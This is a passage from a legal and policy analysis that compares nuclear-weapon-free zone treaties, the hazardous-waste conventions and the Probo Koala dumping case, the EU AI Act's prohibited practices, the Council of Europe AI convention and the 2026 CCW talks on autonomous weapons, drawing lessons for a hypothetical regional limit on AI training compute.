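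No country has built a nuclear weapon while bound by one of these treaties, but this is weak evidence that the treaties prevented anything, because most members had no weapons programme to give up. Kazakhstan, which inherited a large Soviet arsenal, had returned the last warheads to Russia by April 1995, eleven years before it signed the Semipalatinsk treaty. South Africa had built six weapons and destroyed them before the African treaty existed. Argentina and Brazil, which had the most advanced nuclear programmes in Latin America, did not let the Tlatelolco treaty take full effect for themselves until 1994, after they had agreed to inspect each other. The treaties didn't cause these decisions, though they may have made them harder for governments to reverse.

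### Promises from the nuclear powers

The zone treaties cannot bind the nuclear powers, which are outside them. Each treaty therefore has one or more protocols, short companion agreements that outsiders can join. According to the United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties*, any of the five nuclear powers that join a zone's main protocol promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. Diplomats call this a negative security assurance. In most zones they also promise not to contribute to violations of the treaty.

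Some protocols cover territories inside a zone that belong to countries outside it, such as French Guiana or Puerto Rico. France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States have all ratified the one for Latin America. But Britain does not accept that the African zone covers Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with an American military base, although the treaty's map includes it and Mauritius claims it.

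Timing helps to explain which states sign regional bans. France refused for a decade to sign the South Pacific treaty's protocol against nuclear testing, while it tested weapons in French Polynesia. It carried out its last test there in January 1996 and signed the protocol in March, when signing no longer required it to give anything up.

But states may not ratify a protocol even when it requires little of them. President Obama sent the South Pacific and African protocols to the US Senate in May 2011 and the Central Asian one in April 2015. He wrote that the Central Asian protocol "would require no changes in U.S. law, policy, or practice". The Senate had still not approved it in September 2026, according to Hall.

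Some of the nuclear powers that did ratify attached conditions. The International Peace Institute's *Tables of Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones* (2010) record that the United States reserved rights of transit through the Latin American zone and said its assurance would not cover a member that attacked it with the support of a nuclear-armed ally. France and Britain declared that they would not be bound towards a Central Asian state that broke its non-proliferation duties. These conditions probably matter most in a war, when a member would need the assurance.

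### Ships, sea areas and an older alliance

#### Passing through

The Rarotonga and Bangkok treaties ban stationing nuclear weapons, which raises the question of how long a visiting ship may stay. Both treaties let each member decide whether to allow port calls, overflight and transit. Members can therefore keep nuclear weapons out of their permanent bases while admitting warships that may carry them. The American policy of neither confirming nor denying what is on board makes this easier for both the members and the United States.

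New Zealand did not accept that ambiguity. In 1985 its government refused a visit by an American destroyer because it could not establish whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The next year the United States suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand under their alliance, and in 1987 New Zealand wrote the ban on nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships into law. Australia, a member of the same zone, kept admitting American ships. The Rarotonga treaty allowed both policies. The American response was also lawful, but it penalised New Zealand for a ban that went further than its region's.

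#### The Bangkok treaty's waters

The other zone treaties mostly cover land, territorial waters and the airspace above them. The Bangkok treaty also covers its members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. A coastal state controls the fish and minerals there, but the waters are not its territory and other countries' ships may sail through them freely. Article VII of the NPT, which refers only to states' territories, therefore does not cover this part of the zone.

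The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) tried to avoid a conflict by stating in its *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* that the treaty does not affect rights under the law of the sea. But the treaty's protocol asks the nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons anywhere within the zone, even against non-members. The nuclear powers object to this, and also to being unable to fire from inside the zone at a target outside it, which would make large areas of sea useless to missile submarines. The zone's exact boundary is also unclear, because several countries make overlapping claims in the South China Sea.

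The two sides came close to agreement once. After talks in 2011, the five powers were due to sign in Phnom Penh in July 2012. But ASEAN postponed all the signatures, including China's on a separate memorandum, to study reservations from France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)*.

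ASEAN had wanted all five nuclear powers to sign together without reservations. In July 2023 it agreed to explore letting each power sign when ready, provided that power first promised in writing to make no reservations. Two years later, the Malaysian news agency Bernama (2025) reported Malaysia's foreign minister as saying that China would sign once the documents were ready, Russia had indicated that it was ready, and the United States was still reviewing the treaty. *Vice Minister for Foreign Affairs Participates in the Meeting* (2026), from Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that ministers were still reviewing progress on the signing in July 2026. More than thirty years after signing the treaty, its members have no binding assurance from any nuclear power.

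They are still free to ban nuclear weapons among themselves. But because they defined the zone broadly, they have so far not obtained the assurances that the other regions got, at least in part, by asking for less.

#### Central Asia's alliance with Russia

*Central Asia Marks 20 Years of Its Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone* (Asagiri, 2026) notes that the zone borders both Russia and China. The five members' foreign ministers reaffirmed the zone's treaty in September 2026. Four of the five states had also joined the Tashkent treaty, a 1992 defence pact with Russia whose members promise to help each other, including militarily, against an attack. Uzbekistan left the pact in 2012, and Turkmenistan never joined.

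The Central Asian zone treaty leaves its parties' rights and obligations under earlier treaties unchanged. The United States, Britain and France feared that this would let Russia move nuclear weapons through Central Asia or even deploy them there, and wanted a further agreement to prevent this. In 2006, the General Assembly's disarmament committee nevertheless voted to welcome the zone, by 128 to 3 with 36 abstentions.

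The objection had some basis in law, since such a clause gives the earlier treaty priority if the two conflict. But the Tashkent treaty does not mention nuclear weapons, and a general promise of help is a weak basis for a duty to accept them. The same article of the zone treaty also requires members to take all necessary measures to carry out its purposes. A Central Asian government could therefore probably refuse a Russian request. It is less certain that the zone treaty would oblige it to refuse, which worried Western governments. They still signed the protocol in 2014, although the clause remained in the treaty.

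A regional AI ban could run into this problem if one of the five states had already promised to let an ally use its data centres. A clause preserving all earlier agreements would make the ban easier for that state to sign, but it would be safer to list the agreements and state that none of them permits training above the regional limit.

### Hazardous waste: the Basel and Bamako conventions

The Basel Convention of 1989 regulates trade in hazardous waste, such as used solvents or sludge containing heavy metals. It entered into force in 1992 and has about 190 parties, though the United States has signed but not ratified it. An exporting country must describe the waste and obtain the importing country's written consent before a shipment leaves. A party may also go further than the convention requires and ban imports altogether. Once it has notified the other parties, they must help enforce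 the ban by not allowing exports to that country.

Article 11 of the Basel Convention lets parties make separate agreements on the waste trade, including with countries outside the convention, if the terms are "not less environmentally sound" than Basel's own. Parties must notify the convention's secretariat of these agreements. Article VII of the NPT sets no such minimum standard. Agreements under Article 11 don't have to be stricter than Basel, and rich countries have used them mainly to continue trading waste. Basel generally forbids its parties to trade waste with non-parties, but Article 11 lets the United States trade waste meant for recycling with other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries.

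African governments wanted a ban on hazardous waste imports. In 1988, Nigerians had discovered thousands of drums of toxic waste from Italy in the port town of Koko. Many African governments thought Basel's consent system merely legalized such trade, since an official in a poor country might consent for a bribe or without the means to check what was in the drums. In January 1991, members of the Organisation of African Unity adopted the Bamako Convention, which entered into force in April 1998.

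Parties to the Bamako Convention must prohibit and criminalize all imports of hazardous waste into Africa from countries outside the convention, for any reason. They may still trade waste among themselves with consent. The convention also covers radioactive waste, most of which the Basel Convention leaves to other agreements, and hazardous products that the country of manufacture has banned. Each state could already ban imports on its own under Basel, so the Bamako Convention's contribution was these wider definitions and a joint ban. One country's ban does little to protect the region if a neighboring country's port accepts the cargo.

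About thirty of Africa's 54 states have joined the convention. South Africa and Nigeria, two of the continent's largest economies, were still outside it in 2020, so its ban did not apply at some major ports. The convention required the parties to hold their first conference within a year of its entry into force, but they did not hold one until June 2013. For fifteen years they had no regular forum to review national reports or discuss breaches. Enforcement depended on national customs services, many of which had neither laboratories nor enough inspectors. Traders could also describe broken electronics as second-hand goods, which the ban does not cover.

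### The *Probo Koala* in Abidjan

The most serious test came in Côte d'Ivoire, a party to both conventions. In 2006 Trafigura, an oil trading company, used caustic soda to remove sulphur compounds from cheap petroleum aboard a ship it had chartered, the *Probo Koala*, leaving more than 500 cubic metres of foul-smelling waste. In July a contractor in Amsterdam began unloading the waste, found it far more contaminated than expected, and raised the price of treatment from about €27 to about €1,000 per cubic metre. Trafigura declined to pay, so the waste went back on board, and the port let the ship leave.

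In August a newly licensed company in Abidjan accepted the waste for a fee of about $35 per cubic metre. Its drivers emptied their tankers at sites around the city at night. More than 100,000 people sought medical help, and the Ivorian authorities attributed at least 15 deaths to the waste. Trafigura denied that the waste could have caused deaths or serious illness.

The Bamako Convention did not stop the ship. Port officials had no reliable account of the cargo, and the convention had no institution that could have warned them that Amsterdam had found it suspicious. Trafigura also had a legal argument. Both conventions exclude waste from a ship's normal operations if another treaty covers its discharge, and the company treated the material as such waste. Refining petroleum at sea is not a normal part of operating a ship, but the argument shows how much a ban depends on its exceptions.

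Most of the consequences came later and under other laws. In 2007 Trafigura paid the Ivorian government about $200 million without admitting liability, and the government ended its proceedings against the company. The next year an Ivorian court imprisoned the head of the local disposal company and a shipping agent. In 2009 Trafigura paid £30 million to settle a claim brought in London by about 30,000 residents. A Dutch court fined the company €1 million in 2010 for illegally exporting the waste and concealing how dangerous it was. In 2023 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights held that Côte d'Ivoire had violated its residents' rights, including the right to life.

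The Dutch case rested on a European ban on exporting waste to poorer countries. Dutch officials had missed their chance to hold the ship, but Dutch prosecutors could still examine what had happened in Amsterdam and punish a company with business in Europe. The case suggests that an import ban needs help from the countries where the cargo starts, though one case can't prove that export bans generally work better than import bans.

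### What carries over to AI

The legal drafting is the easiest part to copy. A savings clause for AI could be as plain as Article VII of the NPT, but it should also cover bans on selling and using models. A duty like Basel's not to export to countries that have banned imports would be even more useful to the five states, because it would oblige the other 145 parties to stop their companies from offering a prohibited model in the region. Without it, the five would need to negotiate protocols with the countries that have large AI companies, which could take decades, judging by the nuclear record.

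Inspection is much harder to copy. The zones could use the IAEA's inspectors because the NPT already required most of their members to admit them. The Central Asian treaty went beyond the NPT by requiring its members to bring the Additional Protocol into force within 18 months, according to a comparison by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2015). The five have no such agency, so unless the global AI treaty created one, they would have to set up their own to check the 10²⁶ limit.

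AI inspectors would at least have something physical to look for. Suppose an AI chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would then take 7.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or almost 100,000 chips running for 90 days. A data centre of that size uses a lot of electricity and is difficult to hide, although faster chips would reduce the number needed. But inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing, because the same hardware can train a new model or answer questions for users of an old one. Uranium is easier to check because a laboratory can measure how enriched a sample is. Inspectors could tell the size of a finished model from its file, but not how much computation was used to train it.

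The comparison with weapons and waste mostly fails once a model has been trained, because models can be copied. Kazakhstan removed its warheads by sending them to Russia, but a company that moves a model out of the five states can leave a copy behind, and someone with access can send another across a border in minutes without going through customs. People in the region can also use a model on a server abroad, so unless a ban on stationing models in the region's data centres also covered remote access, it would achieve much less than a ban on stationing missiles.

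The bans also differ in whom they restrict. The nuclear zones mainly restrain governments, most of which had already decided against the bomb. A training limit would restrain companies that expect to profit from larger models, which makes the waste trade the closer parallel. The *Probo Koala* carried its waste from Amsterdam to Abidjan because disposal was cheaper there, and a developer can move a training run without a ship. Demand would also make the five states' ban harder to enforce, since many of their own citizens would probably want the banned model, whereas hardly anyone in Abidjan wanted the waste.

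## Europe's banned AI practices and the Council of Europe treaty

The European Union bans ten AI practices in its 27 member states. It is also joining the Council of Europe's wider AI treaty, which bans none. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom are among the treaty's signatories. This is the closest existing arrangement to the invented case of the five states, but the EU's bans concern what people do with AI, not how much computing went into a model, and the treaty is not yet in force.

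The EU's bans are in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state. The treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its 46 member states include every EU country.

### The ten bans

Article 5 of the AI Act contains the bans. Eight of them have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from a German regulator. EU lawmakers added two more in July 2026, and the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date they took effect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, has the current list. The Act prohibits AI systems that:

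- manipulate people with subliminal or deceptive techniques into decisions likely to cause significant harm;
- exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (new in December 2026);
- generate child sexual abuse material (new in December 2026);
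- score people over time on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to worse treatment in an unrelated part of life;
- predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
- infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
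- sort individuals by biometric data, such as facial features, to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation;
- identify people in public places in real time for the police, for example with live facial recognition, outside three exceptions.

Most of the bans cover selling a system, supplying it for first use and using it. The ban on live identification covers only use, so companies may still sell the technology.

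The police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it against an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. All of these uses are allowed only if the country has passed a law permitting them.

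*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of Article 5, distinguishes absolute from relative bans and notes that the article's restrictions are limited in scope. Under the article's wording, for example, the ban on crime prediction applies only to assessments based "solely" on profiling or personality, so it does not cover a system that also weighs verifiable facts linking someone to a crime.

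*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) introduced the two new bans and cites the spread of "nudification" apps as the reason for the first. An app made for that purpose is now illegal. A general image generator is illegal only if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without much technical effort and its provider lacks adequate safeguards. A company can therefore comply by filtering requests and results instead of withdrawing its product. The regulation also postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027.

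The online guide *Chapter II* puts the maximum fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, so one with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €700 million. National authorities could not impose these fines until August 2025, six months after the first bans took effect.

Enforcement started slowly. According to the 2026 regulation, member states were late in setting up their supervisory systems. The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days after the first bans began to apply, but the guidelines are not binding, and authorities still have to judge each case on its facts. Authorities can also punish some of the same conduct under other EU law. In September 2024, before the ban on collecting faces applied, the Dutch data protection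 authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for its database of collected faces.

### Who must obey, and what falls outside

The Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is a company or body that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The Act also applies to deployers, meaning organisations that use a system, if they are located in the EU. It covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. An American recruitment agency that analysed applicants' emotions for a job in Dublin could not avoid the Act by running the software in Texas.

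Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The exemption does not cover systems that also serve other purposes, so if an intelligence service shares its software with the ordinary police, the police must obey the bans.

The Act also exempts systems that exist only for scientific research, and research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market. The second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory in Munich may therefore build a system that infers workers' emotions, but it can't rely on that exemption to test the system on a factory's staff at work. The bans also apply to open-source developers, who are exempt from many of the Act's other rules.

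Of the four targets discussed earlier (building, selling, using and exporting), the EU's bans cover selling and using. The Act doesn't ban any model because of its size. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The provider must assess and reduce the risks, but may still train and sell the model. The company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations could therefore carry it out in the EU.

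### Selling abroad what is illegal at home

European firms may generally export systems that the Act bans at home. No clause expressly permits this, but it follows from the Act's definitions and scope. "Placing on the market" means making a system available on the Union market for the first time, and Article 2 covers providers that put systems into service in the Union. A French company that sells emotion-reading software only to employers in Brazil does neither.

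In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to close this gap by extending the Act to European providers that supply prohibited systems outside the EU, but the final text left out the extension.

Some limits remain. If the French company ran the software itself and sent its Brazilian clients only the results, it would be a deployer located in the EU, and the ban on use would probably apply to it. If a Brazilian subsidiary sent its workers' scores to managers in Paris, those managers would be using the output in the EU. Separate export rules from 2021 require a licence for some surveillance technology, especially when the exporter knows the buyer may use it for repression.

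The EU is stricter about hazardous waste than about AI. It bans exports of the waste to poorer countries, a ban that Trafigura broke. The AI Act does not similarly protect workers in Brazil, who must rely on Brazilian law. The five states would also have to decide whether their companies could supply models above their limit to customers abroad. If they copied the EU's definitions, the companies could continue to do so.

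### The Council of Europe's convention

A Council of Europe committee negotiated the convention with the EU and eleven states outside the organisation. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

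On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed the EU and 20 states as signatories. Fifteen of the states, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, are members of the Council of Europe. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed in its own name.

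Only the EU had ratified the treaty by then. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) records that Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified on 15 May. The US looks very unlikely to ratify while President Trump rejects international control of AI.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the convention then enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if four more governments had ratified on 24 October 2026, it would not have been in force before 1 February 2027.

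#### What it asks of governments and companies

The Council of Europe's convention (2024) obliges governments, not companies. Each party must ensure that its public authorities, and private firms acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must also provide for transparency, oversight, risk assessment and ways for people to complain, and must report on its progress within two years. No court enforces the convention, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose.

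A party must also deal with the risks that other private firms create, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option when it signed, and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would use the AI Act to apply the obligations to firms that sell or use AI systems in the EU, so its declaration doesn't close the export gap.

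The convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. So both European instruments leave out most of what a limit on training would cover.

### The clauses on bans and stricter rules

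Article 16(4) of the treaty requires each party to assess the need for a ban, a moratorium (a temporary halt) or another measure on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but does not require it to adopt a ban. According to the explanatory report, each party decides which uses are incompatible and whether they call for a ban or a milder measure. The report adds that governments should reserve bans for unacceptable risks and review them so that they can lift a ban once the danger has passed.

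Two governments could therefore assess the same emotion-reading software, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the treaty. The other parties can ask whether a government has carried out the assessment, and might object if it was a sham, but they can't insist on a particular result.

Article 22, the savings clause, preserves each party's freedom to grant "a wider measure of protection" than the convention requires. The clause refers to a single party, but the explanatory report extends it to existing and future binding international agreements, which would include a ban that a group of parties adopted together. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, though a court would probably give it weight. The five states could rely on such a clause for a ban on dangerous uses. It would also cover their training limit if a court accepted that the limit protects people. Even if it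 did not, the limit would conflict with little in the convention, which hardly regulates training.

Article 22 covers only what the convention itself allows, so a trade agreement might still obstruct a ban. Article 27(1) lets parties keep applying their earlier agreements, as long as they respect the convention's object and purpose.

Under Article 27(2), the treaty's disconnection clause, parties that are EU members "shall, in their mutual relations", apply EU rules in place of the treaty's on matters the treaty covers. Applying EU rules must not undermine the treaty's object and purpose, and the treaty must still apply in full between EU members and other parties. The clause also covers non-EU parties to the extent that EU rules bind them. That could include Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which take part in the EU's internal market.

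For now, the clause has almost no effect. The Council of the European Union, which represents the EU's member governments and is separate from the Council of Europe, concluded in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that only the Union should become a party. It reasoned that the convention overlaps so heavily with the AI Act that joining it could affect common EU rules, which gives the Union exclusive power to enter into it.

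### One banned practice in three relationships

Suppose a call centre wants software that watches its workers through their webcams and scores their moods. The AI Act bans this unless it is for medical or safety reasons. Suppose also that the convention is in force, and that Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have ratified it.

#### Between two EU states

If a German company offers the software to a call centre in France, the AI Act forbids both the sale and the use. Neither country is a party to the convention, but EU law binds both to it because the Union has joined. If France and Germany later became parties, Article 27(2) would again require them to apply the AI Act between themselves. The sale and use would be forbidden even without that clause, because nothing in the convention gives the company a right to sell.

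#### Between an EU state and a non-EU party

If a Swiss company offers the software to the French call centre, the AI Act applies because the company is entering the EU market. Switzerland can't object under the convention, because Article 22 lets the EU be stricter.

If a French company sells to a Swiss call centre that uses the scores only in Switzerland, the AI Act doesn't prohibit the sale, and Swiss law determines whether the call centre may use the software. Under the convention, Switzerland must deal with the risks and consider a ban if it finds the use incompatible with human rights. The disconnection clause is irrelevant here because it applies only where EU rules bind both sides.

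#### Between two non-EU parties

If a Canadian company sells the software to a British call centre and nobody in the EU uses the results, the convention applies but the AI Act doesn't. The convention neither bans the software nor requires either country to allow its sale. Each government makes its own assessment, so both could be complying fully even if Britain banned the software and Canada didn't.

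Article 22 and the convention's lack of any right to sell protect the EU's bans wherever they apply. Article 27(2) matters more when EU rules differ from the convention's without being clearly stricter, for example on how a person can complain about an automated decision. Two EU states would then follow the EU procedure with each other, without having to work out whether it was more protective than the convention's.

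### Does the clause create two classes of party?

States outside the EU can complain that a disconnection clause gives some parties a privilege. Everyone negotiates the same text, but the members of one bloc may then replace it with rules they write themselves and can change without asking anyone else. In his analysis for the International Law Commission, Martti Koskenniemi acknowledged that a clause open to only some parties can erode a treaty's coherence, but he saw less of a problem where the bloc's rules carry the treaty out more fully.

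The EU can reply that the convention's other parties lose nothing. The convention still applies in full between them and EU members, as the explanatory report emphasises, and EU rules must respect its object and purpose. Countries in a single market also need common rules for trade with one another, and a Canadian company has no obvious interest in which text governs a sale between Germany and France.

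The reply is mostly convincing for this convention. It would be much weaker for a treaty that limited training, because a looser limit inside one bloc, such as the five states' agreement to allow runs of up to 10²⁸ operations, would endanger every other party. A disconnection clause in such a treaty should apply only to rules at least as strict as the treaty's. The Basel Convention sets a similar condition for separate agreements on waste.

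A dispute over votes could be more serious. The parties will meet in a conference that recommends how to interpret the convention. The EU wants 27 votes in that conference, one for each member state, although it will be a single party. If all 20 states that had signed by October 2026 also joined, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes and could outvote all the other parties combined, at least on matters decided by majority.

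The EU responds that its 27 countries all belong to the Council of Europe and shouldn't lose influence because they act jointly. The other parties have some protection. The parties must adopt the conference's rules of procedure by consensus, so any of them can block the EU's plan for 27 votes. The conference's recommendations are not binding, and amendments to the convention take effect only when every party accepts them. If the EU fails to get its 27 votes, the Council of the European Union wants the Commission to propose that member states join alongside the Union, and the disconnection clause would then matter in practice.

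### A ceiling for the EU's own members

The convention sets minimum standards that the EU can exceed, but the AI Act partly limits how much further EU member states can go. One of the Act's purposes is to create a single market in which a system lawful in one country is lawful in all. The Council of the European Union describes the Act's rules as "generally based on full harmonisation". The Act's opening recital, part of the explanatory text before its articles, rules out national restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them.

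The EU AI Act would probably be an obstacle if Spain wanted to ban software that reads shoppers' emotions. The Act bans emotion-reading only at work and in education. Elsewhere it treats such systems as high-risk and allows them under conditions. A Polish supplier that met those conditions could challenge a Spanish ban in court. Spain might achieve part of its aim through data protection law, which lets member states add conditions for the use of biometric data but gives them no general power to ban a product.

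Article 22 of the convention wouldn't help Spain. It preserves the right of a party to be stricter, and the party is the Union.

#### Stricter national bans that the Act allows

The clearest case is remote biometric identification, where Article 5(5) lets member states adopt more restrictive laws. A country can reject all three exceptions for live identification by the police by not passing a law to permit them. It may also restrict identification from recorded footage, which the Act regulates but does not ban.

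Article 2(11) lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and lets them encourage or allow collective agreements that do so. A country could therefore forbid employers from letting software choose whom to dismiss. The exception covers workers' rights, so it would not support a ban on selling the same software for other purposes.

Member states can also ban military and national security uses of AI, because the Act doesn't apply to those uses. A state could forbid its army to use autonomous weapons, for example.

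Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty also lets a member state ask to introduce a stricter rule after the EU has harmonised a subject. The state needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and the problem must be specific to that state. The Commission normally has six months to approve or reject the request. A request based on fears about very capable models would seldom meet these conditions, because the danger would be much the same in every member state.

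#### If the five states were EU members

A training limit of 10²⁶ operations would be a harder case than Spain's ban. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the five could argue that it leaves training to national law. A company would answer that the Act's opening recital mentions development, and that a country can't allow a model to be sold but forbid anyone to make it. The five would have the better argument as long as they did not block models trained elsewhere, but they would still have to justify the limit under the EU's general rules on free movement.

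They might also lack the power to write the limit into a treaty with neighbours outside the EU. The Union claimed exclusive power over the Council of Europe convention because the convention overlaps with the AI Act, and it could make the same claim about a regional ban on selling or using AI. Its 2026 decision calls for a separate assessment of each future agreement, so the question remains open. A treaty that covered only training runs would overlap much less with the Act, so the five would have a stronger case for concluding it themselves.

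## Bans made by willing states when global talks are blocked

Every group of states discussed so far went further than a wider treaty. There is no such treaty for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026, a conference on them again failed to open negotiations on binding rules, although a clear majority wanted them.

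Willing states could write a treaty without the rest, as groups of states did for landmines, cluster munitions and human cloning. Those bans have mostly held among their members, and the two weapons bans have also influenced some countries that never joined. But five European states have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which was never in it.

### How one state can stop the Geneva talks

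The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Each of its five protocols covers one kind of weapon, and a state has to obey only those it joins.

The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if nobody objects. A state that dislikes a planned protocol could stay out of it, but the rule also lets that state prevent the others from writing one under the CCW. Disputes over procedure can also delay the work. Australia (2025) complained on behalf of fifty governments, including its own, about attempts to keep observers from participating fully in meetings.

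The rule has a purpose, since a ban means more if the strongest armies accept it. In 1995 the CCW's parties agreed to a protocol prohibiting lasers designed to blind people, before anyone had used them in war. By May 2026, 111 states had joined it. But few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas several are investing heavily in autonomous drones.

### The review conference of November 2026

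In 2023 the CCW's parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reports that by August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text.

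The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. In it, they ask states to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, to limit the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, and to ensure, where feasible, that the weapons can be switched off. They also rule out transferring responsibility for an attack to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

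#### Four timetables

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating at once. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) described their plan for 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee on the issue, then suggested giving the talks until 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States made a rival proposal on 4 November. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, compared all three proposals with the final decision.

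| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Decision adopted | A text whose legal status is still open | 2028 | 10 a year |

The American paper argued that governments could update a non-binding text more easily as technology changed and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also claimed that autonomous functions can reduce danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons, and it raised procedural objections, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

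#### How many states wanted a treaty

The published counts of supporters measure different things. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to urge the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine, including China, abstained. The resolution did not commit any state to a treaty. Løvold said 130 countries had at some point signalled support for a treaty.

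During the conference, campaigners counted 98 states. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, presents them all as supporters, while Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Only about a dozen states backed the seven's one-year deadline.

#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's opening day, Monday 16 November, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafts through the last two days. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence it describes is consistent with the final document.

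By Thursday evening the main parts of Schialer's proposal were all in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed. A draft on Friday included the term "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework for protocols. The majority kept making concessions through the night. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft called for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with no promise of a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and left out "prohibitions and restrictions".

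The experts will meet for ten days in 2027, from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and for another ten in 2028. They must then report to the CCW's parties and recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol.

The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). There is some progress, because the experts must now write the text itself instead of a list of elements for it. But they must adopt their report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028 too.

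### What the regional declarations promise

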